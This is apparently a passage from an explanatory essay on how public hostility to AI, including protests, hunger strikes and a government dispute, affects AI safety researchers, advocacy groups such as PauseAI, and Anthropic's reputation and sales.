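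Violence may do more harm than disruption. Omar Wasow found in 2020 that violent protests after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. probably moved white American voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent protests in the 1960s helped the Democrats. Those protests involved many thousands of people, so his result may not apply to an attack by one man.

There is no sign that the attacks turned the public in favour of AI. Opposition to local data centres kept rising between March and the summer, and PauseAI's sign-ups peaked in September. On social media, many people cheered the attack. But nobody seems to have compared public opinion of safety groups before and after April, so some damage could have gone unnoticed.

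### What does hostility do for researchers?

Alarm about AI can help research nonprofits hire. Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year to take a fellowship at Pivotal, a safety nonprofit, for a third of the pay. "The world is at risk," he told Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026). He is one person in a city full of AI researchers, and he was responding to the danger he saw, which is different from public dislike of AI.

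Alarm can also draw people away from research. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch, where he may achieve more, though this leaves the field with one fewer researcher.

The main danger for researchers is being mistaken for campaigners. Redwood Research could help investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access, and a lab may be less willing to give access to researchers it considers hostile. Leicht says senior American officials also watch who funds AI safety groups and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's main donors. A research nonprofit that has never organised a protest could therefore lose influence because its donor also pays for protests.

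A hostile public may also see researchers as part of the industry. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts, Daniel Filan, who works at the research nonprofit METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Researchers with friends at Anthropic or OpenAI face similar suspicion, and neither praise for AI nor attacks on it will remove that suspicion. Researchers would probably do more to reduce it by publishing who funds them and reporting results that embarrass the labs.

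Research nonprofits' budgets are safer than their reputations, because they depend mostly on a few committed donors.

### Does a careful image pay for Anthropic?

Anthropic's reputation for safety helps most with people who choose between AI companies, such as the users who switched from ChatGPT to Claude during the Pentagon dispute and perhaps the engineers who left OpenAI for Anthropic. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a small crowd chanting against robot wars and AI surveillance outside OpenAI's headquarters during that dispute.

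Most of the public distinguishes less between the two companies. Sun says many people she talks to regard both as "Big Tech". Some also consider Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two-faced because he worries about workers while selling tools that may replace them. The leader of the July march in San Francisco had the crowd chant expletives at Altman and Amodei.

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that people also protested on the day Anthropic went public, and that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside its offices by December 2. He wants the company to stop using AI to improve its own AI. "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days," he said in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. That threat works best against a company with a good reputation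 to protect, although Callender had earlier spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI.

The government has punished Anthropic more severely than any protester has. After Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, but the label also gave Pentagon contractors a reason to avoid Claude.

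Refusing the Pentagon didn't ruin Anthropic, whose sales kept growing quickly. The refusal also gave customers a concrete reason to believe the company's promises, because giving up a government contract is stronger evidence of commitment than a safety slogan.

Anthropic benefits from public hostility to AI only if it gains more sales from its rivals than it loses because the market is smaller. If hostility made the AI market 10% smaller than it would otherwise be, Anthropic's share would have to rise by about 11%, for example from 30% to 33.3%, to keep its sales the same. A boycott of OpenAI alone is therefore much better for Anthropic than a boycott of all AI products.

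General hostility to AI hurts Anthropic more because the company needs permits for data centres. A customer may choose Claude because Anthropic seems careful, but residents worried about electricity bills have little reason to care which company's models run in a local data centre.

### Would public approval be better for safety?

Public approval of AI should make grants easier to get, because politicians like to fund popular research. But a popular AI programme might pay mostly for better products unless its rules set some money aside for safety.

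Recruitment could improve too, since safety researchers would have less need to defend their connections with AI companies. But commercial labs, which pay far more, would also become more attractive. People like Khoriaty accept low pay because they think the danger is urgent. If everyone around them seemed relaxed about AI, nonprofits might have to pay more to hire the same people.

Advocacy groups would probably lose the most if the public came to approve of AI. PauseAI grew fastest when the news was frightening, and politicians would have little reason to meet its volunteers if voters were content. Rethink Priorities suggests that worry about AI may have been levelling off by early 2025 as people got used to the technology, but that was before the incidents of 2026.

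Public approval of AI would make permits easier for Anthropic to get and bring it more customers, but it would also make a reputation for caution less valuable. Customers who trust every AI company have no reason to pay more for the most careful one, and investors might object if Anthropic delayed a model that the public was eager to use.

People can like a technology and still insist on safety, as airline passengers do. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the Chinese respondents, who were enthusiastic about AI, were less willing than Americans or Germans to give up innovation for safety. A public that approves of AI may therefore support safety rules only when they don't limit innovation much.
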